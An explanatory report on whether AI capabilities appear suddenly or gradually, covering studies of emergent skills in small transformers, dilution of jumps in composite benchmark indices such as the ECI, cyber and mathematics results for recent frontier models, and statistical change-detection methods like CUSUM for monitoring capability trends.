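Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give more systematic evidence in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model of each size will therefore see a jump wherever the runs happen to switch from the failing cluster to the successful one. Another researcher using different seeds may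 see the jump at a different size, or see a smooth climb.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. They also found a real threshold at three layers. No model with fewer layers could do the longer additions, while some models with three were highly successful. But most models had to be larger than that to succeed.

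A repeat of the experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomising its last layers 80 times and training each version further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Beyond 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large did so reliably with only the 10% mixture. Most of these models learned the answer format rather than new knowledge, so the split, though real, is weak evidence about jumps in harder skills.

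If chance helps determine whether the largest models acquire a skill, even a perfect metric will not make them predictable. Suppose the chance that a training run produces a model with some skill is 20% for one generation, then 40%, 60% and 80% for the next three. The average over many runs would climb steadily, but a developer who can afford only one run per generation will find the skill either absent or present.

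### Sparse attention patterns

The most detailed recent evidence is about what happens within a training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. They examined five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. Every run has 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart after the early ones, up to step 143,000.

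The models did four elementary tasks:

- copying, in which the model sees a string twice, the second time without its last token, and supplies that token
- repeating within a text, for example completing "atten" with "tion" because the whole word came earlier
- continuing a numbered list
- working out from a sentence about John and Mary which of them is receiving something

The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, rather than marking answers right or wrong. This probability stayed very low for much of the training run and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied a lot with the random seed, although it came earlier on average in larger models. All ten models at both 160 and 410 million parameters learned the copying task, but some of the smaller ones never did.

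The jumps coincided with changes in attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the standard design for language models) that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards their attention was sparse, meaning concentrated on a few tokens. Copying needed at least two such heads, one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to be copied.

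To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before it and patched in the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the next checkpoint, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance, and patching more heads recovered more of it. So the earlier model could already do nearly everything the task required except find the right tokens.

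Experiments on artificial data suggest why this is hard to learn gradually. A one-layer transformer saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help, so training gives little reward for a partly correct pattern. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model found the right positions for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the model's attention towards those positions, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 bits and no nudging, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless the pattern was one of the simplest. In another task, the model had to find a simple pattern within a longer text. Lengthening the text turned smooth learning into a long plateau, and nudging removed the plateau.

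These jumps may be less abrupt than they look. The probability may have climbed steadily during the 1,000 steps between checkpoints, which are 0.7% of the run. The chart's scale also matters, as it does for time horizons. On a linear chart, a probability that rises tenfold at every checkpoint looks flat until the end. This objection about scale applies less to the artificial tasks than to the Pythia results, because the plateaus and drops in the artificial tasks appear in the loss, which is already on a logarithmic scale.

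The Pythia results also come from single examples. Baherwani and colleagues chose these because performance jumped at different times on different examples of the same task, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually. The timing is also more random for some skills than for others. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested five Pythia runs of three sizes and found that they all became able to continue repeated random sequences at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens of training. Baherwani and colleagues studied only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they say it is an open question whether harder skills in larger models behave the same way.

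The patching result is also of limited use to a monitor because the patch comes from the later checkpoint, which exists only after the model has learned the skill. A monitor could use it to show afterward that the earlier model was close, but could not have detected this at the time.

### Some skills jump and others do not

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for jumps in a far smaller model. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time and counted the correct and incorrect words in its output. Early in training, the word statistics shifted sharply from fragments to real words, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong regard their measures as immune to the objection about all-or-nothing scoring, but that is doubtful for the word counts, because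 a word is correct only if every letter is. If the chance of getting each letter right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 33% to 77%. The study used only one model and one small body of text, so it is much weaker evidence than the Pythia experiments.

Evidence from inside larger models is mixed. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two measures of internal activity in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters jumped between training steps 256 and 512, while a third changed without such a jump. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models' internal representations of numbers improve smoothly from the start of training. Small transformers in the same study also learned nine-digit addition smoothly, but on three-digit addition one of them improved suddenly with one random seed and failed to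 learn with another.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found both sudden and gradual learning within a single training run. It proposes that a model learns a feature in a jump if individual words are enough to identify it, and gradually if it has to combine information from several words. This fits poorly with Baherwani and colleagues, who attribute the jumps to the difficulty of finding the right words to combine. Nobody seems to have a reliable rule yet for predicting which skills will jump.

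Krakauer and colleagues object mainly to the word "emergence". In complexity science, their field, a system has emergent properties if a new, simpler description of it becomes possible, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of individual molecules. This does not require abrupt change. They think that most of what AI researchers call emergence is ordinary learning, and that a claim of emergence needs evidence of new internal structure as well as a better test score. Even if they are right, a rise in addition accuracy from 8% to 80% is still a jump in the indicator that a monitor has to deal with.

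*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, gives the broadest recent assessment. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Other studies have found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. The survey's conclusion seems right for small models and simple skills, where the evidence is now strong, but for the largest models it is mostly an extrapolation.

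### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

If skills do appear abruptly, it may seem odd that the overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how both can be true. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in separate units, which they call quanta, and that the model has either learned a unit or not. It learns the most frequently useful units first. The usefulness of the units follows a power law, so that the k-th unit matters for a fraction p_k of all predictions:

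p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose that learning a unit lowers the loss from b to a on the predictions that need it. After the model has learned n units, its average loss is

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

This is a smooth power law, like the ones researchers observe. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many units divides the remaining excess loss by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The 100th unit matters for only about one prediction in 2,000. Learning it reduces the remaining excess loss by about 0.4%, too little to notice on a chart. But on the predictions that need it, the loss falls from b to a.

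Michaud and colleagues built a dataset from 500 subtasks, some more frequent than others. Each subtask asked whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask abruptly after a plateau, and learned the more frequent ones earlier, but the average loss across all subtasks fell smoothly.

The theory fits real language less neatly. When Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes, some tokens improved at one particular size, but most improved at several. They suggest that most predictions depend on many units at once. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory can then fit gradual improvement as easily as sudden improvement. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model, but in its version networks learn the units gradually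 and in parallel.

The smooth total is no evidence of whether its parts change smoothly or abruptly, so deciding between these accounts requires measuring the parts. Barez and colleagues describe a measure of one such part, a model's ability to use a long text. It subtracts the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, so that most of what the model knows about language in general cancels out. The measure changes abruptly during a short stretch of training in which the overall loss shows only a small bump. They also describe work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who grouped training examples by how their losses changed over time and found groups that the model had learned abruptly with no visible sign in the total loss. A composite capability index is also a total and could hide a jump in the same way.

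### When gradual gains have sudden consequences

Some people think the dispute matters little in practice. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty over a small range of jump heights. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, particularly those that need a long chain of correct steps. Wei similarly argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that 37 is of no use to them even though it is close.

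*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the observed success rate as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuously varying underlying score and τ is the level the task requires. For example, a model might attempt a 100-step task in which any mistake causes failure, while its error rate per step keeps halving.

| Error rate per step | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
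| Chance of completing the task | 0.02% | 1.7% | 13% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | 2.4% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Three halvings of the error rate raise the model's success rate from 1.7%, which most users would call useless, to 61%. Whether this looks sudden depends on how often anyone checks. If the error rate halves every quarter, quarterly checks will also record 13% and 37% on the way. If it halves every month, quarterly checks will record 1.7% and then 61%, which looks like a jump. Smoothing the success rate hides more of the rise. With quarterly halvings, an average of the last four readings is only 28% when the true figure has reached 61%.

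The last row is more worrying for misuse. If an attacker can try 100 times and can tell when an attempt has worked, a single halving raises their chance of success from 2.4% to 82%. The same halving raises the ordinary success rate only from 0.02% to 1.7%, a change that a test of 100 questions could easily miss. The damage could therefore become likely well before the benchmark showed a jump.

Both calculations assume more independence than real models have. Retrying doesn't help if the model always fails at the same step, and METR's results for GPT-5, which consistently passed some tasks and consistently failed others of similar length, suggest that this is common. AI agents can also correct their mistakes, so an error doesn't always make them fail, and the success rate may rise earlier and less steeply than in the table. Society also faces many tasks of different lengths, which models will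 master at different times. The argument works best for a single task with a demanding standard for success, and many dangerous capabilities fit that description.

An all-or-nothing task becomes feasible within a short time whether the underlying skill jumps or gradually reaches the required level, so whether capabilities appear suddenly makes little difference to the harm. It makes a good deal of difference to how early people can be warned, because a monitor can track a gradual gain long before the task becomes feasible.

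### How much warning a smoother measure could give

In the example of the ten-token answer, suppose that p, the chance of getting each token right, starts at 0.50 and rises by 5 percentage points a quarter, and that the monitor wants to know when exact-match scores will reach 50%. In the first four quarters the expected scores are 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.3%, which are hard to distinguish from zero on a test of 100 questions. Over the same period, p rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.65. An exact-match score of 50% requires p = 0.933, and a straight line through the four values of p reaches that value between the ninth and tenth checks. The monitor would have almost a year and a half of warning. The token measure is also comparatively precise, because 100 questions contain 1,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, its standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points.

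This forecast depends on p continuing to rise in a straight line, and on knowing how p relates to success at the whole task. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict the jump, but had not seen substantial evidence that any could. Wei and colleagues had found that the loss improved before the scores did, but they could not use it to predict when the scores would improve. Windows on Theory is pessimistic for a related reason: people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it.

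Howe has since measured the warning time directly in very small models, training 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models became able to continue repeated sequences at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. One alarm was set to detect an attention head that attends to the previous token, which earlier research had identified as a necessary part of this skill. It went off a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared, or about 15% of the training run. Another alarm tracked the training loss, using the best threshold chosen in hindsight. It was just as good at ranking which models would acquire the skill first, but it went off only 50 steps ahead, when the change was practically under way, so a continuous measure does not always give early warning.

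The attention alarm was also prone to false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that had no way to acquire the skill. The alarm went off for all ten. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms, and still gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning in models that could learn the skill. This is a single researcher's work on toy models, but few others have reported both warning times and false alarms.

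Measures of this kind have so far depended on hindsight. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually derive them by taking apart a model that already has the skill, then examining earlier checkpoints to see how the mechanism formed. The standard example is small networks that learn modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces). They memorise the training examples and answer new ones at chance level for a long time, then suddenly get them right. The mechanism responsible grows gradually throughout the plateau, and researchers could see it growing because they knew what the finished mechanism looked like. For a dangerous skill that no model yet has, a monitor would have to guess the mechanism from related skills in weaker models.

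## Can a composite index hide a jump in one skill?

A composite index combines many test results into one number. If one skill jumps while the others improve at their usual pace, the index rises much less than that skill does, and the rise may be too small to distinguish from noise.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose an index is the plain average of N benchmarks. If one score rises by d and the others stay the same, the average rises by d/N. With 41 benchmarks, the number in the ECI, a rise of 40 percentage points on one benchmark raises the average by just under 1 percentage point.

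Averaging also reduces noise, so whether a jump is visible depends on its size relative to the noise. If each benchmark has an independent error with standard deviation s, the average of N benchmarks has an error of s/√N. A jump of size d therefore measures d/s standard deviations on its own benchmark but only d/(s√N) in the average. For 41 benchmarks, √N is about 6.4, so a jump of eight standard deviations, which would be obvious on the benchmark itself, shrinks to 1.25 in the average and would probably go unnoticed.

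If k benchmarks all rise by d, the average jumps by kd/(s√N) standard deviations. This is larger than the jump of d/s on a single benchmark when k exceeds √N, so with 41 benchmarks, at least seven must rise. An average is therefore better than a single benchmark for detecting broad jumps, but worse for detecting narrow ones.

The ECI is a statistical fit, not a plain average. A benchmark's effect on a model's capability estimate depends on the benchmark's sensitivity, w = αp(1 − p), where α is the slope and p is the score the fit expects. A benchmark with an expected score of 50% is almost 13 times as sensitive as one with the same slope and an expected score of 98%. In a least-squares fit, a score d higher than expected raises the capability estimate by about d × w/Σw², where the sum covers every benchmark the model has taken.

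How much a composite index dilutes a jump on one benchmark depends on how many of its benchmarks still separate the models, not on how many it contains. Suppose an index has 40 benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, and the model is expected to score 50% on half of them and 98% on the other half. If it scores 20 percentage points more than expected on one of the 50% benchmarks, its capability estimate rises by 0.4 index points. If only five benchmarks have expected scores of 50% and the other 35 are at 98%, the same result raises the estimate by 1.5 points.

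Estimating model capability and benchmark difficulty together can also hide a jump. When several models do unexpectedly well on one benchmark, the fit can lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty instead of raising the models' estimated capability.

### Claude Mythos Preview on five indicators

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after using early versions internally since 24 February. It limited access to partners who would use the model to secure software, mainly because of the model's hacking skills. *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. The table adds METR's time horizons and the distance from trend that Anthropic calculated later in April.

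| Indicator | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | already near the ceiling | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Writing working exploits for Firefox | two successes in several hundred attempts | reliable success |
| METR time horizon | 12 hours | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |
| AECI | last model in the fitted trend | 5.8 points above the trend |

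Depending on the row, someone who saw only one of these could conclude that almost nothing had happened or that hacking had changed suddenly. On Cybench, the new model solved all 35 puzzles in each of ten attempts, but there had been little room left for improvement.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a gain of 16 percentage points is about ten times its sampling error. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 at 74%, following a revision that Anthropic published with its next model. That revision cut the gain to 9 points although neither model changed, so the scoring was less certain than the sampling.

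The Firefox result is the clearest jump. Anthropic ran 250 trials, giving half marks for partial control and full marks for running code of the model's choosing. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the trials were less independent than they might appear. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the new model still did better than its predecessors. But the test has a single high threshold, so a moderate gain in underlying skill could have produced a large gain in successes.

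METR's estimate barely separates the two models, since the interval for Mythos Preview includes Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. The estimate is also in the range above 16 hours that METR flagged as unreliable. The technology news site The Decoder reported that METR thought the tasks could still identify a much stronger model but could not support precise comparisons. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses the correlation between time horizons and the AECI to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours, longer than the longest task in METR's set.

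Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6 had gained 13.6 points a year on the AECI. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead (5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years). The error bars are wide because most of the benchmarks are too easy to provide much information about a model this strong. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths.

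In this case the composite index did register the jump, probably because the model had improved at many things at once, including reasoning, software engineering and office work. But the index hid the kind of jump, because a reading five months ahead of trend doesn't show that a model has gone from almost never writing a working exploit to doing so reliably.

### One high reading and the model that followed

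Todd points out that a single reading has little effect on a fitted trend. If nine models were released three months apart and the ninth scored 5.8 points above a line fitted to the first eight, refitting the line to all nine would raise its slope by 11%, from 13.6 points a year to 15.1. A line through only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is more than four times as steep as the old trend. The slope ratio that Anthropic uses in its safety policy therefore depends heavily on where the analyst puts the breakpoint.

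Whether a score looks like a jump also depends on which trend it is compared with. Outsiders converted the new model's AECI to the public scale and got about 161, which was on trend for the industry. A reader of Todd's article objected that this was not an independent check, since the conversion used Anthropic's own figures. But the model could be on trend for the industry and still well ahead of Anthropic's own trend, because Anthropic had been behind on the public index.

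Todd considers four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that transfer to longer tasks, and AI speeding up research. He finds the first two the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months.

Nine days later, on 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and acknowledged that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the old AECI line, which is less than a month of progress and within the error bars. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Mythos Preview's larger size explained its distance from the trend. He also suspected that Anthropic had waited longer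 than usual before evaluating it.

Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against a general acceleration by April, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks. It is almost no evidence against a jump, because Mythos Preview could still do everything it could do the week before, and the Firefox results are too large to be explained by a quirk of the index.

If a repeat-measurement rule requires two readings in a row above the line and counts each new release as a reading, Opus 4.7 cancels the alarm about Mythos Preview. To confirm a jump, the monitor needs a second measurement of the same model, preferably with different tests. Tracking the best model so far, as Anthropic does, avoids false reassurance but leaves long gaps between readings. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 had not advanced the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. A model exactly on the old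 trend would not have matched Mythos Preview until September.

### An index for cybersecurity alone

A separate index for each field can limit dilution. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one such index, most of which test how well models write exploits. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview released to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

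A comparison with the AECI is too imprecise to show that the general index diluted a jump in hacking. Seven months is more than the AECI's five, as we would expect from dilution, but the interval easily includes five, and the AECI trend covers only Anthropic's models.

The cyber index was more useful in settling whether GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, as some sceptics had said. Epoch AI found two reasons for the sceptics' view. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were so nearly saturated that they could not have shown a difference. The gap became visible on newer, harder benchmarks. On one that requires complete attacks, Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% and Mythos Preview 29.2%, both well below the maximum.

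A cyber index is still a composite of different skills. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. That number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Anthropic's partners were searching much harder because it had offered them up to $100 million in credits, so those figures may not reflect a jump in skill. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already run other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is unclear. A single index for both skills would make both appear to have jumped.

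### How saturation clips a jump

A benchmark near its ceiling limits how much of a jump is visible, much as a rate cap does. Suppose a model scores 50% on one test and just over 95% on another, both with a slope of 0.1. If its capability then increases, the first score can rise by up to 50 percentage points, but the second can rise by less than 5.

| Real gain in capability (index points) | 8 | 20 | 40 |
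|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the test at 50% (percentage points) | 19 | 38 | 48 |
| Gain on the test at 95% (percentage points) | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

On the easier test, a gain of 40 index points raises the score only 2 percentage points more than a gain of 8 does. That difference is about the sampling error of a 100-question test, so a monitor could not tell a large jump from a very large one.

An index under a rate cap eventually catches up with a jump, but waiting doesn't help with a saturated test, because repeating it only confirms the high score. To detect a jump in time, the monitor needs harder tasks written before the strong model arrives.

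A benchmark's highest achievable score is often unknown because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks had descriptions too vague to solve as intended, so it treats 95% as a perfect score. It suspects the real limit is lower. If the limit is 85% instead of 95%, a score of 83% is almost perfect, and the rise from 74% to 83% implies a capability gain 2.7 times as large.

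As more benchmarks reach their ceilings, the capability estimate depends more on the few hard ones that remain. That reduces dilution, but it makes the estimate noisier and more sensitive to which hard tests exist. If most of them test coding, a model that is good at coding will look good in general.

### Open problems in mathematics

The sharpest jump in 2026 was in solving open mathematics problems, a skill that general indices hardly measure. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a year.

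For comparison, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that notable conjectures have historically had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about two problems from a list of 100 every three years. The estimate is based on conjectures listed on Wikipedia and may be biased, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

The surge began recently. On 20 May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* treats as the first historically significant result by AI. In August, METR could find only three AI solutions from 2026 on several well-known lists of open problems, and thought an acceleration likely but hard to benchmark (*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). On a single day in October, OpenAI published 722 papers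 on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 90 of the problems were in a top 500 ranked by AI. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

General indicators moved much less over roughly the same period. The public ECI rose from an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, and by November METR's time horizon was growing about 1.8 times as fast as its long-run trend. By comparison, the rate of problems increased sixteenfold, from four in a record year to 32 in half a year.

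Mathematical ability did not necessarily jump sixteenfold. Counting solved open problems is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because a model gets no credit until it solves a problem that no mathematician has solved. In mid-2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was a great advance but did not add to the count. Steady improvement after that could have made models able to solve many open problems within a few months.

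The count also depends on effort and publication dates. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that, of the 372 with published results, it fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. A company that tries ten times as many problems will solve more with the same model. Publishing hundreds of results at once makes months of work look like one day's progress. A list of 100 problems will also eventually saturate like any other test, because the solved ones drop out and the hardest remain.

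Even so, a monitor who followed only the general indices would have missed a change that mathematicians experienced as an upheaval. Most benchmarks need an answer key, so they can't include problems nobody has solved. Averaging 41 tests shrinks a jump on one of them by a factor of 41, but a jump in a skill that none of the tests measures isn't counted at all.

### Does a jump have a size?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, questions whether anyone can say how large such jumps are. He argues that this would require a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and he thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. A higher score usually means a better model, but equal differences in score need not be equal differences in ability.

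His best example compares two scales. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on METR's time horizon, but about twice that gap in the index that Ho and colleagues built. The time horizon also rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Taken literally, this means one routine update was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this absurd conclusion, but then the size of the jump depends on the analyst's choice of scale.

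The ECI depends on a similar decision. Its S-shaped curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% as equal gains in capability. With a straight line, the first rise would count for three times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-off ends, and it fitted the data about as well. Lewis grants that this choice affects the details more than the overall picture. He worries more about new benchmarks. If benchmark designers add hard coding tests just as developers produce models that are strong at coding, the index favours those models, and some of the apparent jump comes from the change in tests.

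One reader replied that almost everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. Another said that the ECI and the time horizon do not conflict, because steady gains on one correspond to exponential gains on the other. This is true, as Lewis himself says, but it doesn't settle which scale to use for judging whether a jump was large. A third pointed out that scientists took a long time to settle on a temperature scale, and that engineers manage by asking narrower questions and checking whether their measurements predict the outcomes they care about.

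Lewis also concedes that people can roughly compare the sizes of gaps. The democratic gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States, even though democracy has no natural unit. Similarly, going from two successes in several hundred attempts to reliable success is a large change on any reasonable view, and recognizing it doesn't require a capability scale. Lewis advises replacing general questions with specific ones, such as how many cyberattacks occur and what insurers charge to cover them.

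Expressing a jump in months of progress makes different scales easier to compare, but the objection still applies. Calling Mythos Preview five months ahead requires extending the old trend in a straight line, and whether the trend is straight depends on the scale. A monitor could instead count the months until another developer's model matched Mythos Preview on the same tests. That requires only a ranking of the models, which Lewis accepts, but a five-month lead could not be measured until the five months had passed.

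## What is the fastest way to detect a change in noisy readings?

Once a monitor has chosen an indicator and a scale, deciding whether the latest readings reflect a real change is a statistical problem. Manufacturers began working on it in the 1920s, when they wanted to know whether a machine had gone out of adjustment or had just made a few odd parts. Statisticians have since found the best possible detector for one idealised version of the problem. How useful that detector is for AI monitoring depends on how closely AI data match the idealised version.

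### The problem as statisticians pose it

Readings arrive one at a time. They come from one probability distribution until an unknown moment, called the changepoint, and from another afterwards. After each reading, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for the next one.

The usual way to balance false alarms against delay is to fix the average number of checks between false alarms at a level the organisation can tolerate, then look for the rule that detects a change fastest. Even with an average of 44 checks between false alarms, one can come much sooner because they occur at random. If each check has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, there is about a one in five chance of at least one in the first ten checks.

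No rule is quickest for every possible changepoint. For example, a monitor could set a very low alarm line at the tenth check and high lines at all the others. That rule would be hard to beat for a change just before the tenth check but poor the rest of the time. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, Lorden (1971) addressed this problem in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* by judging each rule by its worst case. This is the average delay when the change comes at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful run of readings.

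### Three charts

The oldest method is the Shewhart chart, named after Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs. It is the alarm on raw readings from the quarterly example, which compares each reading with a line above the baseline (the normal level) and ignores earlier readings. Bourazas, in lecture slides on quality control, says this is perfectly fine for large, abrupt shifts but discards useful information in the recent readings. For example, five readings in a row just below the line are suspicious, but a Shewhart chart gives no alarm.

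S. W. Roberts proposed the exponentially weighted chart in 1959. It applies the exponential smoothing described earlier, with weight λ, and raises an alarm when the smoothed value crosses a set line.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page of Cambridge published in 1954. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. At each check the monitor takes the new reading x and calculates

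S = max(0, S + x − baseline − k)

and raises an alarm when S passes a line h. The allowance k is there so that S drifts downwards while nothing has changed. The maximum stops S from going below zero, so a long quiet spell does not build up a deficit that a real change would then have to work off.

The indicator from the quarterly example has a baseline of 40 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. Here, k is half a standard deviation (2.5) and h is two standard deviations (10). At each check, S changes by the reading minus 42.5. In the series below, the true level rises from 40 to 45 after the fifth check.

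| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 38 | 43 | 39 | 36 | 44 | 46 | 44 | 41 | 49 |
| Reading minus 42.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −6.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 6.5 |
| CUSUM total S | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Smoothed value, λ = 0.2 | 39.6 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

CUSUM gives its alarm at the ninth check, the fourth after the change. No single reading reaches 50, so a Shewhart chart with its line two standard deviations up gives no alarm. The smoothed value ends just below its own line of about 43.3. CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change, because S was last at zero at the fourth check. That date is one check too early because the fifth reading happened to be high. One invented series can't show which method is better, so the averages are given below.

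The choice of k depends on the size of the shift the monitor is meant to detect. Let z be a reading in standard deviations above the baseline, and let δ be the size of that shift in the same units. If the noise is normal, the reading is exp(δz − δ²/2) times as probable after the shift as before it. The logarithm of that ratio is δ(z − δ/2), and adding up these logarithms over the readings gives the evidence for a shift. CUSUM with k = δ/2 computes the same sum without the factor δ, so setting k to half a standard deviation tunes it to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

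In the series above, S ends at 2.3 standard deviations, so the last five readings are about ten times (e^2.3) as probable after such a shift as without one. That ratio overstates the evidence, because CUSUM looks back over the readings and selects the starting point that most favors a shift. With this selection, noise alone takes S past h about once in 39 checks.

### Small shifts and large ones

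*XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999), a manual page for SAS's quality-control software, tabulates how long CUSUM takes to detect shifts of various sizes. The middle two columns below compare its figures for k = 0.5 and h = 2 with delays for a Shewhart line at two standard deviations. The last two columns come from the user site of JMP, a statistics program, and are for charts that detect falls as well as rises and have far fewer false alarms. The noise is normal and independent in all four columns. A delay of 1 means an alarm at the first reading after the change.

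| Size of shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart, line at 2 | CUSUM, h = 2 | Shewhart, lines at ±3 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (checks between false alarms) | 44 | 39 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
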